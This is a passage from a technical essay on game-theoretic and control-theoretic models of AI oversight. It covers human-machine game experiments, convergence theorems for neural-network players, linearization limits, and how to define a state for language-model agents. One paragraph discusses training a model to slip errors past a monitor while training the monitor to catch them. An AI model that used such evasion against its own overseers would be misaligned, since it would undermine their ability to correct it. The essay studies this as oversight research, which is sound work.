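and the machine's had a similar form in the first two experiments. In the third it was the squared distance from a target at (0.5, 0.5). Play again moved from Nash to Stackelberg as the machine sped up, then toward mutually consistent expectations, and finally to the machine's target.

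So the predictions do not depend on quadratic costs. They may still depend on convexity, because these costs are also convex. The exponents in the product add up to less than one, so the product is concave and the cost is bowl-shaped. The experimenters also limited people's actions to between 0.2 and 0.8. A person who searches locally for the smallest bar would not get stuck at a false minimum in this game, but could easily get stuck in a game with several local minima.

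### What the person can see

In 2024 experiments, Isa and colleagues gave one or both players a second dimension. The games were 1×2, 2×1 and 2×2 (the person's dimensions come first), and 30 people played each. A circle that grew and shrank replaced the bar. As the machine adapted faster, play again shifted from the Nash toward the Stackelberg equilibrium, and people's costs fell.

Another 30 people played the 2×2 game with a different display. A 7×7 grid of shaded dots around the cursor showed the cost at nearby positions, with lighter dots for lower costs. People's actions still shifted toward the Stackelberg equilibrium as the machine sped up, but they were generally closer to the Nash equilibrium than with the circle display.

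The grid was shaded as if the machine's current action would stay the same. A person who moves towards the lighter dots therefore follows the same slope as gradient play, which leads to Nash. A person who instead watches how the colour under the cursor changes after a move also takes the machine's reply into account, which leads to Stackelberg. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the grid when the machine was slow, because the grid's forecasts were then accurate, and relied more on the cursor's colour when a fast machine made those forecasts wrong.

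The two displays belong to the same game, with the same costs, players, equilibria and learning rule for the machine, yet people ended up in different places with each display. To predict the outcome from a small model, an analyst therefore needs to know what the overseer sees as well as both cost functions. A report that estimates the effect of looser checks from a model's current behaviour resembles the grid, while a trial period that includes retraining resembles the circle.

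However, the machine's speed may have differed between the two experiments. The circle experiment recorded 60 samples per second and the grid experiment recorded 24. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm implies, the same nominal rate was 2.5 times slower in real time with the grid. At a rate of 0.01, the machine would need about 1.7 seconds to complete most of its reply with the circle and 4.2 seconds with the grid. A slower machine also moves play toward Nash, so some of the effect may come from speed rather than from the display.

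The 2×2 game adds less complexity than its name suggests. With the printed coefficients, the machine's best reply depends only on the sum of the person's two coordinates, and the person's best reply to a fixed machine depends only on the sum of the machine's two. Isa and colleagues also simulated a 64×128 game with randomly chosen quadratic costs and found the same shift from Nash to Stackelberg, but a simple search rule replaced the person.

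### A machine that looks for the person's optimum

A machine that can steer people to its own optimum might also be able to find theirs. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) tested a machine that has the same cost function as the person but cannot measure it and observes only actions.

In the 1×1 game, the person chose an action *h* and the machine chose an action *m*, with a shared cost of h²/2 + m²/2, which is lowest when both are zero. The machine started with an estimate of the best pair of actions and updated it over rounds of two trials. In the first trial, it held its own action at the current estimate, and the person's reply became the new estimate for *h*. In the second, it moved one-for-one with the cursor, and the value where its own action settled became the new estimate for *m*. If the person replies perfectly, the estimate for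 *h* is right after one round, and the error in the estimate for *m* halves in every later round. Eighty people played this game, ten from each of eight starting estimates, and the machine's estimates converged quickly, close to the simulated path. They also converged in the 1×2, 2×1 and 2×2 games, with 20 people in each.

This cost has no term that couples *h* and *m*, and coupling made the small games of checks and caution unstable. A shared cost of h²/2 − 3hm + 5m² does have such a term, and it is still convex with its minimum at zero. With the same settings and a person who replies perfectly, the machine's error under this cost eventually grows by about 31% per round. If the machine updates its guess for *m* with half the step size, the error instead shrinks by about 6% per round. Shared interests and convexity are therefore not enough for this method to converge without a suitable step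 size. Isa and colleagues mention pilot experiments in which the method converged for the coupled costs of the earlier studies, but they leave general conditions for convergence to future work.

The experiment also becomes impractical as the games get larger. Each round needs one baseline trial plus one trial for every entry of the matrix that links the two players' actions. The 1×1 game therefore needs two trials and the 2×2 game needs five, but a 64×128 game would need 8,193. At 25 seconds per trial, a single round of that game would take a person about 57 hours.

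A more recent version tests one randomly chosen direction per round. Isa (2026) states in the poster *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* that the hidden cost then approaches its minimum at an exponential rate. The claim assumes that the cost is smooth and satisfies the gradient-domination inequality, as some nonconvex costs do, and that the directions the helper tries meet a further condition. If the other player is noisy, the cost only comes within some distance of the minimum, and that distance grows when the helper reacts more strongly. The poster gives no proof, but its assumptions are closer to those that a neural network might satisfy.

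### Who chose the cost

In all of these experiments, the experimenters chose the person's cost and displayed it continuously. Isa and colleagues call this a key limitation of their study, though it also leaves no doubt about what participants were trying to minimise. In the 2023 preprint's experiments, participants received a fixed two dollars however small they kept the bar that showed their cost. The close match between theory and behaviour therefore shows that people can minimise a simple quantity on a screen, and that game theory then predicts where they end up. An overseer of a language model has no such display, and may have goals that change or that nobody can write down.

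*Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* partly removes this limitation. A robot helped 20 people with wrist movements and estimated each person's cost function from how they moved. For a representative participant, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds. This suggests that a cost function can describe behaviour that nobody prescribed, at least for a short physical task. However, a settled estimate does not show that the person was minimising that cost, since an estimate can also settle on the wrong model.

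Equilibrium predictions also depend on whether one person or two people control the actions. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks. Pairs of people mostly reached Nash solutions, but people who played both sides alone, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions.

The choice of games limits what these experiments show about stability more than the prescribed cost does. All the quadratic games that Chasnov and colleagues and Isa and colleagues gave to people have a Nash equilibrium that is stable under gradient play, so the experiments tested which resting point people reach, not whether they drift away from an unstable one. The same equipment could test for this drift with the costs from the game of checks and caution at a = 2 and b = −2. Gradient play predicts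 that a person who starts slightly off balance will end at the edge of the screen.

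## Convexity: what survives when each player is a neural network

The Washington group gave its participants cost functions that were convex in each player's own action. A neural network's training loss is not convex in its weights, so a theorem that relies on convexity needs a new proof before it applies to a neural-network player.

### What convexity does in the proofs

As in the game of checks and caution, convexity of each player's own cost makes every critical point a Nash equilibrium but doesn't make play converge. Many convergence proofs use a stronger property, monotonicity, which concerns all the players together. Let x be the list of all players' choices, x* an equilibrium, and g(x) the list of every player's own slopes. If steps are very small, gradient play changes half the squared distance to x* at the rate

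−(x − x*)ᵀ(g(x) − g(x*))

A game is monotone if the symmetric part of its game Jacobian (the average of the matrix and its transpose) is positive definite everywhere. If the smallest eigenvalue of this symmetric part never falls below some μ > 0, half the squared distance to the equilibrium x* changes at a rate of at most −μ‖x − x*‖². Play then approaches x* exponentially fast from any starting point, and x* is the only equilibrium.

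The game of checks and caution with a = b = 2 is monotone, because the symmetric part of its Jacobian is the identity matrix. With b = −2, the Jacobian is symmetric and has an eigenvalue of −1, so the game is not monotone.

### Convex in the output, not in the weights

Suppose that the AI's caution *m* is the output of a network with two layers and one weight in each, so that m = w₁·w₂. If the overseer holds *h* at 0.5, the AI's cost is m²/2 − m, which is convex in *m* and lowest at m = 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give m = 1 and a cost of −0.5. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the cost is 0. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so the cost is not convex in the weights. *Deep Online Convex Optimization with Gated Games* (2016) notes that even a linear network loses convexity in its weights. LoRA also multiplies two trained matrices, so it has the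 same problem.

Researchers call this situation hidden convexity: the cost is convex in what the network produces, but not in the parameters that produce it.

The weights can also add critical points that the hidden game does not have. The slopes of the AI's cost are (m − 2h)·w₂ and (m − 2h)·w₁, and both are zero at w₁ = w₂ = 0, whatever the overseer does. If an incident gives the overseer a standing reason to check more, as in the earlier example, the point h = 1, m = 0 becomes critical. It is not an equilibrium, because the AI's best reply to h = 1 is m = 2, and the real equilibrium is still at h = 0.2, m = 0.4. The extra critical point is a saddle, so learning from a random start almost surely does not converge to it.

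With other networks, gradient play from a random start can converge to spurious solutions. In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) studied hidden bilinear games, in which two players' parameters pass through smooth functions and the outputs enter an ordinary zero-sum game. They proved that gradient play can converge to points that exist only because of the shape of those functions, and that the set of starting points that lead there can have positive volume. If the hidden game has two options per player and play avoids these points, it typically cycles. Each player's weights then move back and forth along a single curve, because the opponent can change only the speed and direction of travel along it.

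### Games with nowhere to settle

A single learner whose cost rises in every direction always has a lowest point, and under mild conditions gradient descent reaches a critical point. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, showed that no similar guarantee exists for two learners. One of the counterexamples is a zero-sum game in which each player controls one number and player 1's cost is

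xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

The only critical point is x = y = 0, where both players are at a local maximum of their own cost, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in these choices. If *r* is the distance from this point, gradient play with very small steps changes r²/2 at the rate r² − x⁴ − y⁴, which is positive when 0 < r < 1 and negative when r > √2. Play therefore ends up in the ring between these distances. The ring contains no critical point, and play goes round it forever.

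Letcher proved that several better algorithms also almost surely fail to converge in this game if their learning rates are small enough. These include alternating updates, the extra training term of Mescheder and colleagues, and methods in which each player anticipates the other's learning. In a second game, both players' losses rise to infinity in every direction and the only critical point is again a strict maximum, so any algorithm that avoids strict maxima and stops only at critical points must cycle or diverge.

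The existence of a good equilibrium does not guarantee convergence either. Letcher changed the second game in a small region around its critical point, turning that point into a strict minimum for both players and leaving play outside the region unchanged. Shrinking the region can make the chance of convergence from a random start arbitrarily small. Convergence proofs usually rely on some quantity that falls at every step, such as the loss of a single learner or the distance to the equilibrium of a monotone game. Letcher's games rule out any such quantity for algorithms that meet the two requirements and keep play bounded.

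Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, found the same problem in a game very close to a solvable one. In the zero-sum game with cost xy, where one player minimises and the other maximises, simultaneous gradient play spirals outward. The extra-gradient method, in which players look one step ahead before they move, spirals in to the solution. Hsieh and colleagues added a small term, ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), to the cost. The average outward drift on a circle of radius *r* is then proportional to r²/2 − 3r⁴/8, which is zero at r² = 4/3. Play drifts toward this circle from both inside and outside, and extra-gradient gets stuck there as well. The remedy that works in the original two-variable game therefore fails in another that differs from it by an arbitrarily small amount.

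In another of their examples, a stable solution does exist, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels play that approaches from outside. Their theorems cover noisy gradients, alternating updates, and several updates by one player for each update by the other.

Convergence to equilibrium can fail even when every player's cost is convex. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers finite games in which players choose probabilities, so each player's cost is linear, and therefore convex, in its own choice. It gives a game with three options per player in which no continuous, deterministic rule of play converges to the Nash equilibria from every starting point, provided that the rule leaves players at rest once they are at an equilibrium. The proof is topological and relies on the equilibria forming a closed loop. If all play flowed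 steadily down to the loop, a thin tube around it would have the same holes as the space of all possible choices. This is impossible, because the tube has a hole and the space has none.

The game is degenerate, since a loop of equilibria disappears after almost any small change in the payoffs. For nondegenerate games, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that converges, but it moves play straight toward an equilibrium computed in advance, and no fast general method for computing one is known. Their preprint, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), extends the non-convergence result to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than about 0.09 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. This version covers a set of games with positive volume, but it also assumes that play rests at every approximate equilibrium. The theorem does not cover random rules. Two players who change strategies at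 random will eventually land near an equilibrium, though only after an exponentially long time.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if a computationally practical rule converged in every game, then P would equal PPAD. Every problem in the class PPAD, which includes computing Nash equilibria, would then have a fast algorithm, and most computer scientists think that is false.

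These counterexamples are all small, but the warning applies to games of every size. Nobody will prove that gradient methods converge in every game between neural networks. Letcher and Hsieh et al. both leave open whether the networks that people actually train get caught in such cycles. A convergence theorem has to assume some structure that excludes the counterexamples.

### A substitute for convexity

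Gradient domination, which made policy gradient work for one player in linear-quadratic control, has a version for two. Yang, Kiyavash and He (2020), in *Global Convergence and Variance-Reduced Optimization for a Class of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems*, named it the two-sided Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Let one player choose *x* to minimise f(x, y) while the other chooses *y* to maximise it. The condition requires, at every point,

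(slope in x)² ≥ 2μ₁ · (f − lowest f that x could reach)  
(slope in y)² ≥ 2μ₂ · (highest f that y could reach − f)

for some positive μ₁ and μ₂. A player with no slope then has nothing left to gain, so every critical point is a Nash equilibrium. Costs can satisfy the condition without being convex: x² + 3·sin²x·sin²y − 4y² − 10·sin²y does, with μ₁ = 1/16 and μ₂ = 1/11. There may be several equilibria, but in a zero-sum game they all have the same value.

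Yang and colleagues proved that alternating gradient play converges exponentially fast under this condition, if an equilibrium exists and the slopes don't change too abruptly. Each round reduces the sum of how far *x* is from the best worst-case result it could secure and one tenth of how much *y* could still gain.

The proof needs one player to move far more slowly than the other. If *l* limits how fast the slopes change and both μ₁ and μ₂ are *l*/10, the slow player's step is 1/1,800 of the fast player's. The error bound then shrinks by one part in 36,000 per round, so it takes about 25,000 rounds to halve, though actual play may converge much faster. The difference in speed also matters outside the proof. Yang and colleagues observed that play with equal learning rates may fail to reach an equilibrium even when both rates are small.

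### Why taking turns helps

In simultaneous play, each player responds to the other's previous position. In the game of checks and caution with a = b = 2 and a step size of 0.5, simultaneous play from h = 1, m = 0 goes to (0.5, 1) and then to (−0.75, 1), so the distance from the equilibrium grows from 1 to 1.25. If the AI instead waits for the overseer's new choice before it moves, play goes to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (−0.25, 0), and the distance shrinks to 0.25.

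In simultaneous play, each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − γ)² + 4γ², where γ is the step size. Taking turns removes the 4γ² term in the long run, as long as γ is below about 0.62. It also raises the largest step size at which play converges from 0.4 to 0.67. Without the squared terms in the costs, simultaneous play spirals outward at every step size, while alternating play with moderate steps circles at a bounded distance.

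Alternation removes an error that comes from acting on old information. It cannot create an equilibrium in Letcher's game, and it doesn't help with b = −2. At a step size of 0.1, deviations then grow by about 11% per round, slightly faster than in simultaneous play.

### From random weights to an equilibrium

According to *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023), the first global guarantees for games with hidden convexity held only in continuous time and for a special kind of two-player game. This left a gap between theory and training. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) proved that ordinary alternating gradient steps find an equilibrium when both players are two-layer networks. This is, to their knowledge, the first such guarantee, and it is the strongest positive result so far for games between networks.

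Their game is zero-sum, with the cost

I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G)

where F and G are the outputs of the two networks on their training data. I₁ and I₃ are strongly convex, which means that they curve upward at no less than some fixed rate μ in every direction. I₂ couples the players and is bilinear, so it is linear in each network's outputs if the other's stay fixed. The game of checks and caution with a = b = 2 fits this form, because its gradient play is the same as in the zero-sum game with cost h²/2 + 2hm − m²/2.

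The proof first derives the two-sided PL condition from hidden convexity. The slope of the cost with respect to the weights is its slope with respect to the outputs multiplied by the network Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. (The game Jacobian is a different matrix.) Let σ be the smallest singular value of the network Jacobian, which measures how strongly the weights can move the outputs in the direction where they have least influence. The PL constant is then at least μσ². In the tiny network m = w₁·w₂, the squared slope is (m − 2h)²·(w₁² + w₂²) and the AI could still gain (m − 2h)²/2, so the constant is w₁² + w₂², which is zero only at the false critical point, w₁ = w₂ = 0.

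The convergence theorem of Yang and colleagues therefore applies as long as σ stays away from zero. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that, with high probability, σ starts away from zero if the weights are drawn at random from a suitable Gaussian distribution and the network is wide enough. They then have to show that training does not bring σ close to zero.

Because the network is smooth, its Jacobian changes gradually with the weights. If the Jacobian changes by at most β per unit of distance in weight space, σ stays at least half its initial value within a distance of σ/(2β). For the tiny network with starting weights (1, 1), σ is √2 and β is 1, so this safe radius is about 0.71. The false critical point is outside it, at a distance of 1.41. After an incident, the nearest weights that produce the equilibrium value m = 0.4 are about 0.52 away. A direct path to them stays inside the safe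 region, but a long spiral might leave it.

The proof rules out long spirals by bounding the total length of the training path. Under the PL condition the steps shrink geometrically, so their total length is at most a constant times the square root of the initial error. If this length is smaller than the safe radius, training never leaves the region where the PL condition holds, and it converges exponentially fast to a Nash equilibrium.

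The sum is small enough in a wide network because many weights contribute to each output, so each weight has to move only a little. In the theorem's bounds, σ grows with the square root of the width while β does not, so the safe region expands as the network gets wider.

The theorem's path bound also requires training to start close enough to an equilibrium. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that random weights satisfying the bound are already "mildly close" to one. In a monotone game, by contrast, play converges from any starting point.

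### Ten million hidden units

The theorem requires each player's network to have on the order of n³/d hidden units, where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* the number of inputs. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, that is 10 million hidden units, ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and a factor of μ². The first layer alone would have a billion weights, or a million for every training example. Doubling the number of examples would multiply the required width by eight. With a million examples and 1,000 inputs, the formula gives 10¹⁵ hidden units, far more than any network has.

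Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare this cubic growth with results for a single network that minimises one cost, where the required width grows only linearly in *n*. They attribute the difference to the more general costs they allow, which require much stronger control over the path of training.

The width requirement is sufficient for convergence, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Much narrower networks may converge too, so the formula can't predict the width at which training starts to fail.

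### When interests are partly shared

*Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (Chao and Etesami, 2026) extends the PL condition to any number of players with any mix of interests. Each player's cost has to satisfy the PL inequality in that player's own parameters while the other players' parameters stay fixed. Critical points are then still Nash equilibria. Linear-quadratic games satisfy the condition if the policies stay bounded and the starting states cover every direction.

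The extended condition guarantees much less than the zero-sum version. Even players with identical interests can get stuck at a poor equilibrium. If both minimize (x − 1)²(y + 1)² + (x + 1)²(y − 1)², the point (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium with a value of 2, although the value at (1, 1) is 0. The extended condition also doesn't guarantee convergence. The game of checks and caution with b = −2 satisfies it with a constant of 1 for each player, but gradient play diverges from the game's only equilibrium.

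Chao and Etesami therefore add a further condition, under which play converges exponentially fast when one randomly chosen player updates at a time. The condition compares each player's slope with the effect of that player's move on the other players' costs and best replies, and requires a certain ratio to stay below 1. For b = −2, the ratio is 2 in the direction in which play escapes.

They also propose an algorithm that corrects each player's step when the condition fails. At h = 0.1, m = −0.1, an overseer following its own slope checks more, which moves play further from the equilibrium. With suitable settings, the algorithm reverses this step and doubles its size, and play returns to the equilibrium. But computing the correction requires knowing both players' costs and best replies. The algorithm is a way to calculate an equilibrium, and players who each follow their own cost would not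 behave like this.

### A language model and its overseer

Language models come close to meeting some of the conditions of Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's theorem. The theorem requires smooth activation functions (the nonlinear steps between layers), and many transformers use GeLU, which is smooth. Hidden convexity is also plausible, because the expected reward for a single prompt is linear in the probabilities of the possible responses, and many training methods add a strictly convex penalty for diverging from the original model.

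The network Jacobian is a harder problem. A language model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which flattens as the model becomes certain. With two possible responses, the derivative of the probability *p* with respect to the difference in scores is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The PL constant depends on the square of such derivatives, so over this range it drops by a factor of about 640 if the curvature in the probabilities stays the same. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore weaken the guarantee.

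Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, while practical networks are typically deep. No comparable guarantee for games between deep networks seems to have been published by late 2026. The proof also relies on random initial weights to get a well-conditioned Jacobian, but fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights.

The theorem also assumes that the coupling between the players is known and fixed, so each player can compute exact gradients. An overseer's judgments provide only noisy samples. Yang and colleagues allow for noise under the two-sided PL condition. With constant steps, play reaches a neighbourhood of an equilibrium, and with shrinking steps it converges, but more slowly. Their result does not repair the path-length argument, because noisy steps add to the length of the path even when they cancel out.

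The zero-sum assumption is the most serious mismatch with oversight. A game between an overseer and a model that share some goals can resemble the unstable b = −2 game. Adding layers or width would not stabilise that game, because it is already unstable in the outputs.

The theorem fits better when a developer deliberately sets two networks against each other. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list debates between language models, adversarial attacks and systems in which a verifier checks a prover among the zero-sum settings that motivate their work. If a developer trains one model to slip errors past a monitor and trains the monitor to catch them, the developer can choose opposed rewards, alternate the updates and add strongly convex penalties to both costs. The proof supports each of these choices for two-layer networks, but they still need to be tested in deep networks.

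## Known dynamics: how far a linear approximation reaches

The convergence theorem for neural-network players applies to very complicated policies, but it assumes that the players know how their outputs affect each other's costs. Linear models assume more, namely that an action's effect on the state is proportional to the action's size, and that whoever solves the model knows the proportions. No real system fits this exactly. The usual defence is that a linear model only has to hold near the point where the system comes to rest, because a smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance.

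### The linearization theorem

The Hartman–Grobman theorem makes this defence of linear approximation precise. Suppose a state x changes at the rate f(x), and that f(x*) = 0. The linear model replaces f(x) with A(x − x*), where A is the matrix of derivatives of f at x*. If no eigenvalue of A has zero real part, then close enough to x* the paths of the real system match those of the linear one, apart from a continuous distortion of the coordinates. If the linear system returns to x*, the real system also returns when it starts close enough.

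The theorem applies to the dynamics of learning as well as those of the state. For gradient play with very small steps, the matrix is the game Jacobian with its sign reversed, so the eigenvalue tests from the earlier sections are valid near a critical point of any game with smooth cost functions.

The eigenvalue condition excludes borderline games, such as the audit game of Agarwal and colleagues and the game with cost function xy that Hsieh and colleagues perturbed. In these games, terms missing from the linear model determine whether play spirals in or out.

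### The size of the neighbourhood

The theorem guarantees that a neighbourhood exists, but gives no lower limit on its size. Suppose that a single number x changes at the rate

x' = −x + k·x³

with k positive. At x = 0 the derivative is −1 whatever k is, so the linear model is always x' = −x, which returns to zero from anywhere. The full rate is −x(1 − k·x²), which points back toward zero only if |x| is below 1/√k. That limit is 1 for k = 1 and 0.01 for k = 10,000. With k = 10,000 and a start at 0.02, x goes to infinity by t ≈ 0.14. The linear model predicts that it will have fallen by 13% in that time.

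The game of checks and caution can have the same problem. If a = b = 2 and we add −k·h⁴/4 to the human's cost and −k·m⁴/4 to the AI's, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are still 1 ± 2i. With very small steps, play returns to the equilibrium from any distance below 1/√k but moves away from any distance above √(2/k). For k = 10,000, these distances are 0.01 and about 0.014, so a linear model that is exact at the equilibrium wrongly predicts that play will return after a disturbance of 0.02.

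A linear model's prediction of instability holds however small the neighbourhood in which the approximation is accurate, but the instability may not matter in practice. If x' = x − k·x³, zero is unstable, but x approaches 1/√k or −1/√k from any nonzero starting point. For k = 10,000, those points are only 0.01 from zero. A prediction of instability therefore carries over from the linear model more easily than a guarantee of stability does, but someone still has to find out how far the system would move.

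To find the radius, an analyst needs to know how fast the derivatives change away from the critical point. In the first cubic example, a bound on the second derivative over a suitable range is enough to prove that x returns to the critical point from distances up to 1/√(3k), which is 58% of the true limit.

### Regions of attraction in machines with known equations

A system's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it returns to rest. Estimating it is hard even for simple machines. In *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Fici, Wahby and colleagues (2026) studied a two-wheeled balancing robot with a four-number state and a control voltage limited to 2.2 volts. They linearized its equations at the upright position and designed a linear controller. To certify a region, they looked for states where the remaining nonlinear terms are too weak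 to stop the linear part from restoring balance. The certified region was highly conservative, so they also simulated randomly chosen starting states and counted those that reached the certified region. This combination works because they had the robot's equations and could run as many simulations as they liked.

*Control Lyapunov Functions for Optimality in Sontag-Type Control* (2026) acknowledges that regions proved by linearization can be arbitrarily small. Exact certification also typically fails beyond 20 dimensions, according to Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) in *SCORE*. Their alternative samples states and estimates the worst case statistically, which gives a confidence level instead of a proof. They compared it with an exact method on a two-dimensional oscillator.

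When the region is small, engineers can add a second controller for the states outside it. In *Reachability Guarantees for Cart-Pole Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), one controller swings a pole on a cart upward until the state enters a certified ellipsoid, and then a linear controller takes over. An overseer could similarly make routine corrections for small deviations and take the system offline after large ones. The ellipsoid has no obvious counterpart in oversight, so the overseer would have to choose the switching point by judgment.

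### Learning when the dynamics are nearly linear

Han, Razaviyayn and Xu (2023), in *Policy gradient converges to the globally optimal policy for nearly linear-quadratic regulators*, extended the one-player result of Fazel and colleagues by adding a nonlinear term to the dynamics:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + C·φ(x(t)) + B·u(t)

The policy has the same structure, u = −K₁·x − K₂·φ(x). The learner is given the functions in φ but not the matrices A, B and C. It observes the full state and can restart the system at will. Because the transitions contain no noise, ordinary least-squares regression recovers the three matrices exactly, with high probability, from a modest number of samples.

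The nonlinear term may give the cost many false minima, and policy gradient from an arbitrary start can end in one. Han and colleagues avoid them by first solving the problem without the nonlinear term, then starting policy gradient from that solution. If φ changes slowly enough, the true optimum lies close to this linear solution, and the cost is strongly convex in a region that contains both. Policy gradient then converges exponentially fast.

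"Slowly enough" is a strict requirement. The permitted rate of change of φ is proportional to (1 − ρ)⁷, where ρ is the factor by which the controlled linear part shrinks per step. In a system that loses 5% of its deviation per step, φ may change only 1/128 as fast as in one that loses 10%, all else equal. Han and colleagues note that the condition is only sufficient, and in their simulations the method could still converge when φ changed faster than the limit.

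*Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) has a similar gap between proof and experiment. Its theorem guarantees stability only in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, but in the experiments the learned controller worked from a wide range of starting states. More recently, Li and Xie (2026) still assume exactly linear dynamics in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, though they expect their method of proof to extend further.

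These results relax the assumption of linear dynamics, but all of them are for one player. They don't address the problem that appears when a second player with partly shared interests learns at the same time.

### Repeated approximation in games

A planner can build a new linear model whenever the situation changes, rather than use the same one everywhere. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019) do this for several players in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games*. Their algorithm simulates the game under the current policies, approximates the dynamics as linear and the costs as quadratic around the resulting path, and solves that simpler game with the coupled Riccati equations. It then moves the policies toward the solution and repeats.

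Moving all the way to the new path often made the algorithm diverge, because that path lay outside the range where the approximations held. A small fixed step, such as 1% of the way, usually worked. In control problems with one decision-maker, a planner can choose the step size by checking that the cost falls. This check doesn't work in a game, because a step that lowers one player's cost may raise another's.

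Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested the method on three simulated people swapping places in a narrow hallway. Of 500 runs with random initial strategies, 6 failed to converge. Most of the rest fell into three patterns that differed in who made way for whom, and the initial strategies determined which pattern emerged. In five outliers, the people came within half a metre of each other, although the cost functions penalized distances under a metre.

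The paper does not prove that the method converges from every starting point. The path where it stops may not be a local Nash equilibrium, because the approximation drops some of the coupling between one player's cost and another's actions. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of state components. One round took less than 8 milliseconds with 14 components, so at the same rate of growth, a round with 4,096 components could take about two days.

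The method also worked on a real robot that crossed a room with two people in it. The robot solved the game again every quarter of a second, so when one person turned sharply without warning, its next plan took the turn into account. Frequent replanning might carry over to oversight even where the convergence results do not. But it still depends on a model, supplied here by the experimenters, of how everyone moves and what everyone wants.

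Limits on the players' actions cause further problems. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (2026), which is motivated by shared human-machine control, provides a method for games with such limits. However, its bound on how far play strays from the equilibrium path applies only to games without them, so it does not cover an overseer, whose actions are always limited.

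### Small errors in an exactly linear model

A linear controller can also fail when the system is linear, if a coefficient in the model is slightly wrong. An optimal controller that sees the whole state has a safety margin. With one control input, it keeps the system stable as long as its actions have more than half of their intended effect. But overseers rarely see the whole state. For example, they estimate an error rate from a sample of outputs and act on the estimate.

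In 1978, the control engineer John Doyle proved that optimal controllers lose every guaranteed margin when they work from estimated states. His counterexample has two state components, one action and one noisy measurement. Let *q* be the weight on the state relative to the weight on the action, *s* the strength of disturbances relative to measurement noise, and *g* the ratio of the action's real effect to its assumed effect. With F = 2 + √(4 + q) and D = 2 + √(4 + s), the system can be stable only if

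1 − (D + F − 4)/(2DF) < g < 1 + 1/(DF)

For q = s = 1, this range runs from about 0.88 to 1.06. For q = s = 10,000, an action 0.01% stronger than assumed is enough to destabilize the system. Both the estimator and the controller are the best possible for the assumed model.

Doyle concluded that engineers have to test the margin of each design. He also suggested designing the estimator as if the system had extra noise, which makes it suboptimal for the model but may make it more tolerant of errors. His warning is relevant to an audit rule optimised for a language model's estimated reactions, since those estimates will be off by far more than 0.01%.

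### A state for a language-model agent

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a control loop in which the model is the system, human feedback is the signal, and the learning algorithm is the controller. Analysing such a loop with a linear model requires a state, an operating point to linearize around, and derivatives at that point.

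A state contains everything about the present that affects what happens next. For a language model with fixed weights, that is the text so far. For an agent, which uses tools and works over many steps, the state also includes stored memory, files it has changed and websites that other people are changing. Listing all this is possible in principle, but the state gets longer with every token (a chunk of text that the model reads or writes), whereas the matrix A requires a state of fixed length. It is also unclear what counts as a small deviation, since deleting "not" from an instruction is a tiny edit with a large effect.

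Some researchers turn each text a model produces into a vector, called an embedding, and follow the vector over time. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a model settled into a stable region when it repeatedly paraphrased its own output, but not when it was instructed to negate it. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated paraphrasing ends in cycles of fixed length, and that switching prompts or models along the way barely disrupts them. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) found with an older, small model that two undisturbed runs from the same prompt often ended in different places. How long an inserted text affected a run depended on how much of the history the software kept.

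These experiments are evidence that text loops can settle and that their settings matter. But a text's embedding is not a state in the strict sense, because two texts with nearly the same embedding can lead to different next steps.

Local stability analysis best fits a looped language model, which applies the same layers repeatedly to a hidden vector before producing an answer. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines fixed points and local stability for this vector in the standard way. But these definitions apply to the model's internal computation on a single input, which does not include the overseer.

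### An operating point and derivatives

An agent mid-task has no resting point, because it is supposed to make progress. A linear analysis can instead follow a reference path, as Fridovich-Keil and colleagues do, if someone can predict that path. Averaged over weeks, an oversight process might have an operating point, such as a steady audit rate and error rate. An analyst could estimate these rates from records, but a new tool, user group or model version can change them before there is enough data.

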